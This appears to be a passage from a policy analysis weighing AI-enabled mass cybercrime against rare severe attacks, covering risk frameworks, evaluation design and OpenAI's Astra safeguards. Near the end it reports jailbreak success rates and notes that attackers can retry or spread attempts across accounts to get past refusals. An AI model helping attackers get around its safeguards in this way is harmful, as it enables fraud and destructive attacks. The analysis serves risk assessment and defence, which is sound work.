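The two totals are closer if the comparison uses the worm survey's direct estimates of total damage. The table shows how much cybercrime would have to rise to add as much harm as each worm estimate.

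| Worm estimate | Added harm per year | Equivalent rise in all cybercrime ($500 billion) | Equivalent rise in business losses ($200 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model, low end | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Risk model, high end | $10 billion | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters' direct estimates ($10 billion to $33 billion) | $23 billion | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Experts' direct estimates ($15 billion to $67 billion) | $52 billion | 10.4% | 26% |

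The last column counts only what businesses and public bodies lose or spend because of attacks. This is arguably a better baseline for AI that finds and exploits software flaws, since most of the money individuals lose goes to fraudsters who don't need an exploit. A 20% rise in business losses would add $40 billion, less than the $52 billion that the experts' direct estimates imply.

That reversal depends on survey baselines that Halstead and Righetti consider implausibly high. The experts expected worm damage to grow about 4.5-fold and the superforecasters about 3.3-fold. If damage grew by those ratios from the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year, the increases would be only $3.5 billion and $2.3 billion, both within the risk model's range.

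The cybercrime total is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% rise could add $1 billion to $10 billion. This range matches the worm model's by coincidence.

### The break-even rule

Another way to compare the two is to ask how much more likely a severe attack would have to become to match a given rise in ordinary cybercrime. If AI raises the yearly probability of an attack, the added expected harm is the increase in probability times the damage. Setting this equal to the added mass harm and dividing by the damage gives:

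added yearly probability = added mass harm / damage per severe attack

A 1% rise in cybercrime that costs $500 billion a year adds $5 billion. An attack that would cost $100 billion adds the same expected cost if its annual probability rises by 5 percentage points, for example from 3% to 8%. A 20% rise in cybercrime adds $100 billion a year, as much as one additional $100 billion attack every year.

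| Rise in cybercrime | Added mass harm | Break-even for a $100 billion attack | Break-even for a $1 trillion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of $500 billion | $5 billion | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% of $500 billion | $100 billion | One more attack every year | 10 points |
| 1% of $200 billion | $2 billion | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% of $200 billion | $40 billion | 40 points | 4 points |

In the worm survey, the median expert estimated that AI raised the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion by 29 percentage points, while the median superforecaster estimated 10 points. If every such attack cost $100 billion, the expected added losses would equal a 5.8% rise in the cost of all cybercrime by the expert's estimate and a 2% rise by the superforecaster's. If every attack cost $10 billion, the rises would be 0.6% and 0.2%.

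The rule also applies to smaller severe attacks. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about $2.5 billion, so two more like it each year would cost as much as a 1% rise in cybercrime, and forty more would cost as much as a 20% rise.

The break-even rule treats a certain loss of $5 billion a year as equal to a 5% yearly chance of losing $100 billion. Many people would consider the second worse, because firms that could absorb a small loss every year might not survive a single large one. For anyone who holds this view, the break-even increase in probability is smaller.

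### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

Suppose that AI raises all cybercrime by 5%, which adds $25 billion a year, and raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion worm by 10 percentage points, which adds an expected $10 billion a year. The 5% is invented. The 10 points come from the superforecasters, but their forecast covers any worm that costs at least $10 billion, so $100 billion per attack is a high estimate. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, to make the two totals equal.

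| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cybercrime | 5% | 2% |
| Yearly cost of the crimes that AI affects | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| Damage per severe attack | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Kinds of severe attack, each adding $10 billion | 1 | 2.5 |
| How long the added severe harm lasts, relative to the added mass harm | Equally long | 2.5 times as long |

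Each change is by a factor of 2.5 because both totals are products. Most of these assumptions could easily be wrong by that much. Smaller errors can also combine to reverse the ranking. For example, if cybercrime rises by 3% and there are two kinds of severe attack, severe attacks add $20 billion and mass attacks add $15 billion. Using the experts' 29 points instead of the superforecasters' 10 reverses the ranking alone, since it raises the total for severe attacks to $29 billion.

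The worm model caps damage at about $150 billion per attack. If severe attacks follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 billion and has a tail index of 0.9, raising the cap to $10 trillion increases the mean damage from $7.5 billion to $16 billion. With an index of 0.7, the mean increases from $13 billion to $51 billion.

If the worm model's results grew in proportion to a higher ceiling, the top of its range would go from $10 billion to about $21 billion or $40 billion, equal to a rise in cybercrime of about 4% or 8%. A higher ceiling could therefore make the worm total larger than the harm from a 5% rise in cybercrime, but it would not by itself make it larger than the harm from a 20% rise.

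The worm model leaves out several other kinds of severe attack, including physical sabotage. Matching a 20% rise in cybercrime would take ten other kinds if each added $10 billion, or a hundred if each added $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti chose to study data-destroying worms partly because they seemed more worrying than the alternatives, so the other kinds probably add less on average than worms.

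GovAI's threshold for a catastrophic grid attack is a week-long blackout for 100 million people. If each of them lost $200 of output a day, a little below the American average, the blackout would cost $140 billion. Raising the yearly chance of such a blackout by one percentage point would then add $1.4 billion to the expected yearly cost, about as much as a 0.3% rise in cybercrime. This calculation ignores deaths and lasting damage to equipment, but it also ignores work that people could catch up on later.

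The added risk from worms could be brief if defenders adapt quickly. Halstead and Righetti expect it mainly in the first three months after an AI system's release, and they expect defenders to start benefiting within a year. Software patches can't stop people from being deceived, so the rise in fraud may last longer. If worms added $10 billion in harm for one year and mass attacks added $25 billion a year for five years, the mass attacks would total $125 billion.

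The severe risk could last longer than this if each new AI system brings another period of danger. If a new system came out every six months and each one raised the risk for three months, the risk would be higher half of the time. Attackers are also getting faster. Surnow reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Several respondents in the worm survey doubted that even four months of early access to AI would be enough for defenders, who have a lot of software to protect.

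### How likely a trillion-dollar attack is

A loss of $1 trillion is about 1% of the world's yearly output. A Ukrainian minister claimed that NotPetya cost his country 0.5% of its GDP. If he is right, a trillion-dollar attack would have to cost the whole world about twice as large a share of its output as NotPetya cost Ukraine.

This seems very unlikely, partly because the states most capable of it rarely attempt destruction on this scale outside a war, whether with malware or with missiles. Individual hackers would need patience and coordination to do as much, because the most damaging attack would require stockpiling many exploits and releasing them all at once. Most criminals would rather use an exploit as soon as it can earn them money, which gives defenders a chance to discover it.

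Defenders also have plenty of money and strong reasons to spend it on security. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars would suffer badly if ordinary security measures stopped working. A company that spends $100 million on using AI to search its own software will probably find most of the flaws that an attacker could find for $10 million. According to Surnow, Anthropic says Mythos helped large technology companies find unknown flaws five to ten times faster than before, and that they found more than 10,000 within a month of its release. The world spends about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, so doubling that for a year would cost a fifth as much as a single trillion-dollar attack.

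The argument from spending is more convincing for mass attacks than for severe ones. Fraud and ransomware grow over months or years, so banks and firms can see the losses and respond. A stockpiled attack might give no warning. Halstead and Righetti note that large worms became rarer after 2005 because earlier ones had pushed defenders to improve security, but that improvement came only after the damage.

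Firms also have little reason to pay to protect others, so if infected firms bear only a fifth of the damage, as they did with NotPetya, they will tend to spend much less on prevention than would be worthwhile for society. States' restraint could fail in a war, and AI may give similar abilities to people who lack that restraint.

The historical record is too short to settle the matter. If the chance of a trillion-dollar attack had been 1% a year, there would have been an 85% chance of seeing none in sixteen years. Even at 10% a year, the chance of seeing none would have been 19%.

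A short record doesn't show that the probability is high, though. Both groups in the worm survey put the chance of a worm causing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026 at about 0.1%, assuming no further AI progress. If AI tripled that chance, as the superforecasters expected it to do for $10 billion attacks, the chance would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Assuming $3 trillion in damage, that would add $6 billion a year in expected losses, as much as a 1.2% rise in cybercrime would. To match a 20% rise in cybercrime, AI would have to add 3.3 percentage points, 33 times the respondents' baseline.

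The respondents' estimates could be off by a factor of ten because the probabilities are so small. If the true baseline were 1% and AI tripled it, that would add $60 billion a year. Trillion-dollar attacks seem very unlikely, but it would still seem unreasonable to leave them out of the total.

### Harm that dollars leave out

Espionage can do great harm without costing the victim much money. In 2015, Chinese hackers stole security clearance data on millions of Americans from the US Office of Personnel Management. Halstead and Righetti cite a cost estimate of $760 million, which is too low for the theft to count as a severe attack, although the data could be useful to a rival's spies for decades. Neither total includes harm to national security or stolen intellectual property. Including them would raise the estimated harm from elite attackers, but it would raise the estimated harm added by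 AI only if AI makes these attackers more successful. There is little evidence so far that AI helps the strongest states much.

Preparation for wartime sabotage is even less visible in the data. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, Chinese state hackers kept access to American critical infrastructure, in some cases for up to five years before anyone discovered them. Such access may do almost no damage until somebody uses it. But if there were a 1% chance each year of a war in which it caused $500 billion in damage, it would add $5 billion to expected annual harm. Counting this harm would mainly raise the total for elite attackers, because few criminals would have the resources or the motive to wait that long.

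Deaths from hospital disruption could add to either total. UNICRI argues that cybercriminals once tended to avoid crimes that directly caused death, because they didn't want police attention. It says that disrupting essential services, including in ways that lead to deaths, became common as crime-as-a-service brought in people with less expertise. This suggests mass attacks do more harm than their cost in dollars implies. But severe attacks reach hospitals too, as when NotPetya infected every Windows computer in one American hospital network and nearly all of those in a group of Ukrainian hospitals.

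UNICRI gives no number of deaths. At $10 million per death, close to the value American regulators use, AI would have to cause 500 more deaths a year to add as much harm as a 1% rise in cybercrime.

The same loss also hurts poorer victims more. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. In 2017, average income in Germany was 17 times that in Ukraine, so a dollar would be worth 17 times as much to the average Ukrainian as to the average German. By the minister's figure, NotPetya cost Ukraine about $560 million. That would be equivalent to a German loss of $9.5 billion, nearly as much as the estimated cost of the attack worldwide.

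The NotPetya example shows that severe attacks can hurt poor countries badly, but the adjustment probably increases mass attacks' share of the harm overall. Mass attacks often take money directly from individuals and small firms, which have smaller reserves than a multinational company. Surnow expects that an attack costing a large company millions could put a small one out of business. The effect is weaker for investment fraud, because its victims must have savings to lose.

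Mass fraud also causes suffering that surveys of losses don't measure, including the trauma of its victims and the abuse of people forced to work in scam centres. If AI makes scams more profitable, gangs may traffic more people to run them, but if it can hold the conversations itself, they may need fewer. Lukosiute and colleagues think that the harms they couldn't quantify, including those to national security, may well exceed the ones they could.

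## Choosing which AI capabilities and users to test

Nobody can yet say with confidence which kind of attack adds more harm, but developers still have to decide what to test before they release a model. Testing whether hobbyists can run more scams has little in common with testing whether a model can break into a power station, and developers rarely have time for both. Companies and lawmakers have already partly made this choice in how they define severe harm.

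### Definitions that favour severe attacks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But OpenAI closely tracks only capabilities that meet five criteria, including that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. A gradual rise in fraud would probably fail that criterion, because banks and police can respond as it grows.

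The dollar figure, "hundreds of billions," is high even for severe attacks. Halstead and Righetti take it to mean more than $100 billion. Taken literally, it means at least $200 billion, which is more than the $193 billion in Lloyd's worst worm scenario and about twenty times the estimated cost of NotPetya.

California's SB 53, a law on how AI developers manage catastrophic risks, sets a much lower threshold of $1 billion, but the damage has to come from a single incident. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, at about $2.5 billion, would meet it. A wave of fraud that took $10,000 from each of ten million people would cost $100 billion and still not count, because each theft is a separate incident.

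*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, compares several companies' cyber thresholds. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind set its threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", but gave no dollar figure. Expected harm can include the damage from several attacks, so this wording doesn't require a single disaster, though "high-impact" seems to exclude petty theft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the focus on severe risks.

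Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned AI that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, also without a dollar figure. Halstead and Righetti note that Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves out cyber risk. The company restricted access to Mythos anyway, so a company can take precautions against a risk its policy doesn't cover.

GovAI points out that company frameworks typically focus on discrete events, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could also cover AI that scales up many smaller attacks. The code lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" among the risks that developers must assess and reduce. GovAI's reading is plausible but not certain, because much bulk phishing isn't sophisticated.

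| Text | Damage figure for cyberattacks | One incident or accumulated harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Not stated, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 wording) | None | Added expected harm from high-impact attacks |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | None | Leaves out cyber risk |
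| California's SB 53 | $1 billion | One incident |
| EU code of practice | None | Possibly both |

How a rule counts harm can matter more than the dollar limit it sets. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion. A $1 billion limit on accumulated harm would apply to almost any model that criminals find useful, but the same limit applied to each incident separately wouldn't cover a model that doubled petty fraud.

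Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote the ransom notes, which demanded up to $500,000. If every victim had paid the maximum, the ransoms would have totalled $8.5 million. Reaching $1 billion would take nearly 120 such campaigns, and SB 53 would presumably still treat them as separate incidents.

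Some company thresholds cover mass harm. One of Meta's describes widespread economic damage from automated scams, including those in which a fraudster spends weeks winning the victim's trust. OpenAI's framework is less consistent. Its lower cyber threshold, called High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. OpenAI says this is dangerous partly because it could increase the volume of existing attacks. That seems hard to reconcile with the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

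### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with many lesser harms. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's higher threshold, the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Applying that rule to every model that might raise cybercrime by 0.2% would halt development of most useful models, because a model that can write a good business letter can also write a phishing email.

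A second argument is about warning time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it hosts on its own computers. This argument fits mass attacks well because they build up over months, but a worm might do most of its damage within days. Also, nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

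The argument also depends on someone noticing when AI increases cybercrime, and GovAI thinks the data are too incomplete to detect gradual increases. A developer can see suspicious activity in its own accounts, but not how much money those users went on to steal. GovAI suggests watching for indirect signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in hiring by fraud operations.

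The same gap in the data makes a threshold for accumulated harm hard to enforce, because nobody could prove that one model had raised cybercrime by 20%. Such a threshold would also need a time limit, since even a small yearly loss becomes large over enough years. Halstead and Righetti recommend that developers count expected costs over roughly the first 6 to 12 months.

These are good reasons to reserve a halt in development for possible catastrophes, but not to skip testing for mass harm. Jackson and colleagues warn that a focus on novel, unlikely threats can hide smaller changes in common attack methods. A developer that finds such a change can respond with a much milder measure than a halt, such as limiting accounts that send messages in bulk.

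### Matching tests to the four factors

No single test can estimate all four factors in expected harm.

| Test | What it helps to estimate | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with novices | How many more people could attack, and how often they would succeed | How many of them would choose crime |
| Cost per completed attack | Whether more attempts would pay | How soon criminals would run out of victims |
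| Social engineering | The chance of deceiving a victim | Whether the money would reach the thief |
| Unattended throughput | Attempts per attacker | How banks and email filters would respond |
| Exploit development | Success at the hardest step of a worm | Whether the attacker could finish and release the worm |
| Long network intrusions | Success across many linked steps | How alert staff would react on a real network |
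| Industrial systems | Whether an intruder could cause physical disruption | How far the disruption would spread |

The first four tests mostly help estimate mass harm, and the last three mostly help estimate severe harm. The division isn't strict, because an AI system that can run a long intrusion unattended could shut down one critical company or steal from a thousand small ones.

### Tests for mass harm

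In a trial with novices, researchers give half the participants access to the AI and compare how many in each group complete an attack on a practice target. Such trials have to be large when success is rare. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The results also depend on which tools the comparison group may use. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model only with earlier AI can make a steady rise in harm look acceptable. If five models in a row each raised novices' success by 20% over the one before, each increase would look modest, but together they would raise success about 2.5-fold. OpenAI avoids this problem in principle by comparing models with the tools available in 2021, but few people now work without any AI, so this comparison becomes less realistic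 every year.

The cost of a completed attack is more informative than the cost of an attempt. Suppose an AI system holds 1,000 scam conversations at $3 each, and five end in a payment. Each theft costs $600. If victims lose $500 on average, nobody would run the scam for long. If the price of a conversation fell to $2, each theft would cost $400, and the scam would become profitable for anyone with access to the system. A small change in cost can therefore have a large effect on the number of attacks. Few of the company thresholds that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measure cost. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. An early version of OpenAI's framework mentioned a doubling of productivity, but OpenAI later dropped that measure.

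Tests of unattended throughput measure how much of the attacker's time each attack needs. If a system needs ten minutes of help per attack, one person can run 48 attacks in an eight-hour day. Reducing the help to one minute raises that to 480. A test that records only whether the system succeeds would miss this tenfold increase.

Social engineering is harder to test realistically. Study participants may be more suspicious than usual, or less careful because they have nothing to lose. An attacker also needs several more steps to get from a click on a link to a theft. The best trials would probably follow the deception through to a simulated payment, with a bank's normal checks in place.

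### Tests for severe harm

Exploit development should have its own test because Halstead and Righetti think this step keeps most attackers from building destructive worms. The test should record whether an exploit works without any action by the victim, how much control it gives and how many systems it affects. A high score on easier exploits is only weak evidence that an AI could help someone build such a worm.

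But many severe attacks need no elite exploit. In the attack on Transport for London, the hard part was taking over the network. A test of long intrusions would show how much AI helps with that part. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), from Google DeepMind, found that existing tests often overlooked hiding from defenders and keeping access for a long time, two of the skills needed to take over a network. The researchers used over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to find the stages where AI could cut attackers' costs most, then built 50 challenges covering the whole attack. Testing these challenges separately still can't show whether a model could complete all the stages in a row.

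Tests on industrial systems need replicas of the equipment, because a mistake on a live power grid could cause a blackout. A replica can show whether an attacker with AI could open the right circuit breakers, but not how many homes would lose power or for how long, because those depend on the rest of the grid and the engineers who repair it.

All three tests should include moderately skilled users. Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for leaving it unclear whether they describe what a novice or an expert could do with the model. A few specify the user's skill level. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and one of Magic's describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

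This choice of user can determine whether a test detects new attackers at all. A test with only experts shows how much more dangerous AI makes people who may already be dangerous. If only novices take part, they may all fail, and the researchers would learn nothing about the 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers at the next skill level.

Small trials can miss a dangerous capability, though. Suppose 20 moderately skilled hackers each spend three months trying to build an elite exploit with AI, and all fail. That would be strong evidence against the worm survey's scenario, in which a quarter of such hackers succeed. But the result would also be consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%, and 14% of individual professionals would be 1,400 to 14,000 people. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 participants. No trial will be that large, so 20 failures should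 reduce concern but not eliminate it.

### A choice between two models

Suppose a developer has two models and time for one more study. Model A doubles the number of phishing messages novices can send but adds little to exploit development. Model B helps experts write exploits but adds little to phishing. Most of the numbers below are invented.

Crimes that start with novices' phishing cost $20 billion a year, and the novices who send half of the messages start using Model A. If the extra messages worked as well as the old ones, they would add $10 billion in harm. Criminals probably reach the easiest victims first, so the developer assumes the extra messages work half as well and expects them to add $5 billion.

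The developer knows only what experts can do with Model B. It estimates a 30% chance that Model B would also let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits. In the worm model, that would add $1 billion to $10 billion in harm a year. The developer uses $10 billion, partly because the range describes medians and the mean is probably higher. The expected added harm is 0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion a year, so Model A looks worse.

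One possible study is a trial of Model B with moderately skilled hackers. Suppose the trial succeeds 90% of the time if the model has the dangerous capability, and wrongly appears to succeed 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a success, the probability that the capability is real rises from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. After a failure, it falls to about 5%. The other possible study measures how well Model A's extra messages work.

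| Result of the study | Model A | Model B | More added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further study | $5 billion | $3 billion | A |
| A's extra messages work as well as the old ones | $10 billion | $3 billion | A |
| A's extra messages work a tenth as well | $1 billion | $3 billion | B |
| B's trial succeeds | $5 billion | $7.9 billion | B |
| B's trial fails | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | A |

The trial of Model B would reverse the ranking if it succeeded, which has a 34% chance. The phishing study would reverse it if the extra messages worked less than 30% as well as the old ones. If the developer thinks this result is more than 34% likely, the phishing study is more likely to change the ranking. It would probably also be quicker.

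Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning over thresholds that classify a model as simply safe or dangerous. They propose Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities by probabilities, so that a new test result changes every estimate that depends on it. But the results depend on probabilities that someone has to supply. If the developer had started with a 10% chance for Model B instead of 30%, even a successful trial would have raised it only to 50%, and the two models would have tied at $5 billion.

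The developer may not need a ranking, because it could limit bulk messaging on Model A and restrict exploit development on Model B. The ranking matters when the same staff have to build both safeguards, or when the company can delay only one release.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model it designated as Critical.

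OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Most of the evidence that OpenAI published concerns exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser, and it turned an ordinary user's access into full control of a well-protected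 operating system.

These results are impressive, but neither attack in the expert assessments is an elite exploit. The browser attack works only if the browser opens a particular file, and the operating system attack works only for someone who already has access to the computer. "Critical" and "elite exploit" are different standards, and a model could meet either one first.

The announcement also gives no results from trials with novices or moderately skilled hackers. If Astra needs no human intervention, the user's skill should matter less. But an attacker still has to choose a target, set up the tools and use the access. OpenAI also describes the model as working "without a person guiding each step", so a person may still need to guide some steps. Testing moderately skilled users with an unrestricted version would show how much guidance the model needs, and therefore whether it mainly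 strengthens experts or enables new attackers.

Astra went on general release on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI has since applied the Critical label again, to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed for finding flaws and writing exploits that it made available to a few approved customers in November 2026. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI says the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. This is again evidence about exploits and expert users.

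In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. The announcement does not mention changing the definition of severe harm. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI added that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release.

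### Which attackers the safeguards stop

Safeguards also bias the answer, because they hinder some attackers more than others. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Astra, compared with 41% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times against Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer.

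Retrying after a refusal helps an attacker who needs one good exploit more than an attacker who needs thousands of answers. It also gives the AI company more chances to notice the attacker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter refusals for users the company has flagged as possibly high risk. An attacker with money and patience can spread attempts over many accounts, which a hobbyist is less likely to do. Refusals may do less against phishing, because a request for a fake invoice reminder can look the same as a request for a real one.

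Halstead and Righetti asked the 21 respondents in the first wave of their survey to compare the risk of a $10 billion worm under three policies, assuming the survey's AI scenario. In the first, anyone can download the model, which has no safeguards. In the second, the company keeps the model on its own computers and trains it to refuse harmful requests. In the third, the public gets that restricted version while four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers use an unrestricted one. After four months, anyone can download the unrestricted version.

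Respondents disagreed widely about how much the second and third policies would reduce the risk. They generally expected refusals and similar safeguards to hinder mainly hobbyists and individual professionals, since more sophisticated attackers could get around them. Many also worried that a capable group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. If that happened, failing to stop one elite attacker would also undo the protection against thousands of weaker ones.

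The value of such safeguards therefore depends on who would cause the added harm. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that AI guarantees elite exploits to everyone from individual professionals upwards, and that a safeguard stops every individual professional and nobody else. With Halstead and Righetti's median estimates, AI would add about 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of a destructive worm, and the safeguard would remove about 6 of them. With the superforecasters' medians, it would remove about 3 of 34 points. With the experts' medians, it would remove none of the 18, because the experts didn't expect individuals to manage the rest of the worm.

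The same safeguard could be much more useful against fraud, because most of the people who might gain from AI there are unskilled. But it would have to recognise harmful requests that involve no hacking. A company that tests its refusals only on requests for exploits won't know whether they work against fraud.

A head start for defenders works differently because it lets them fix flaws that any attacker could use, including a state. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and patching times support their doubt. If 90% of users install a patch within three months, a flaw defenders fix in the first month is mostly gone when the model becomes public, but one they fix in the fourth month may still be open on many machines.

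OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities spread. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its own limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. Small organisations that no vetting programme has approved are the defenders most likely to lack access, and they are also common targets of mass attacks.

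Halstead and Righetti suggest that giving defenders early access to a model and paying them for the software flaws they find with it might reveal more about its abilities than standard tests do. Defenders work on real software and have a reason to push the model as far as it will go. But most vetted defenders are experts, so their results would show little about what a novice could do with the same model.
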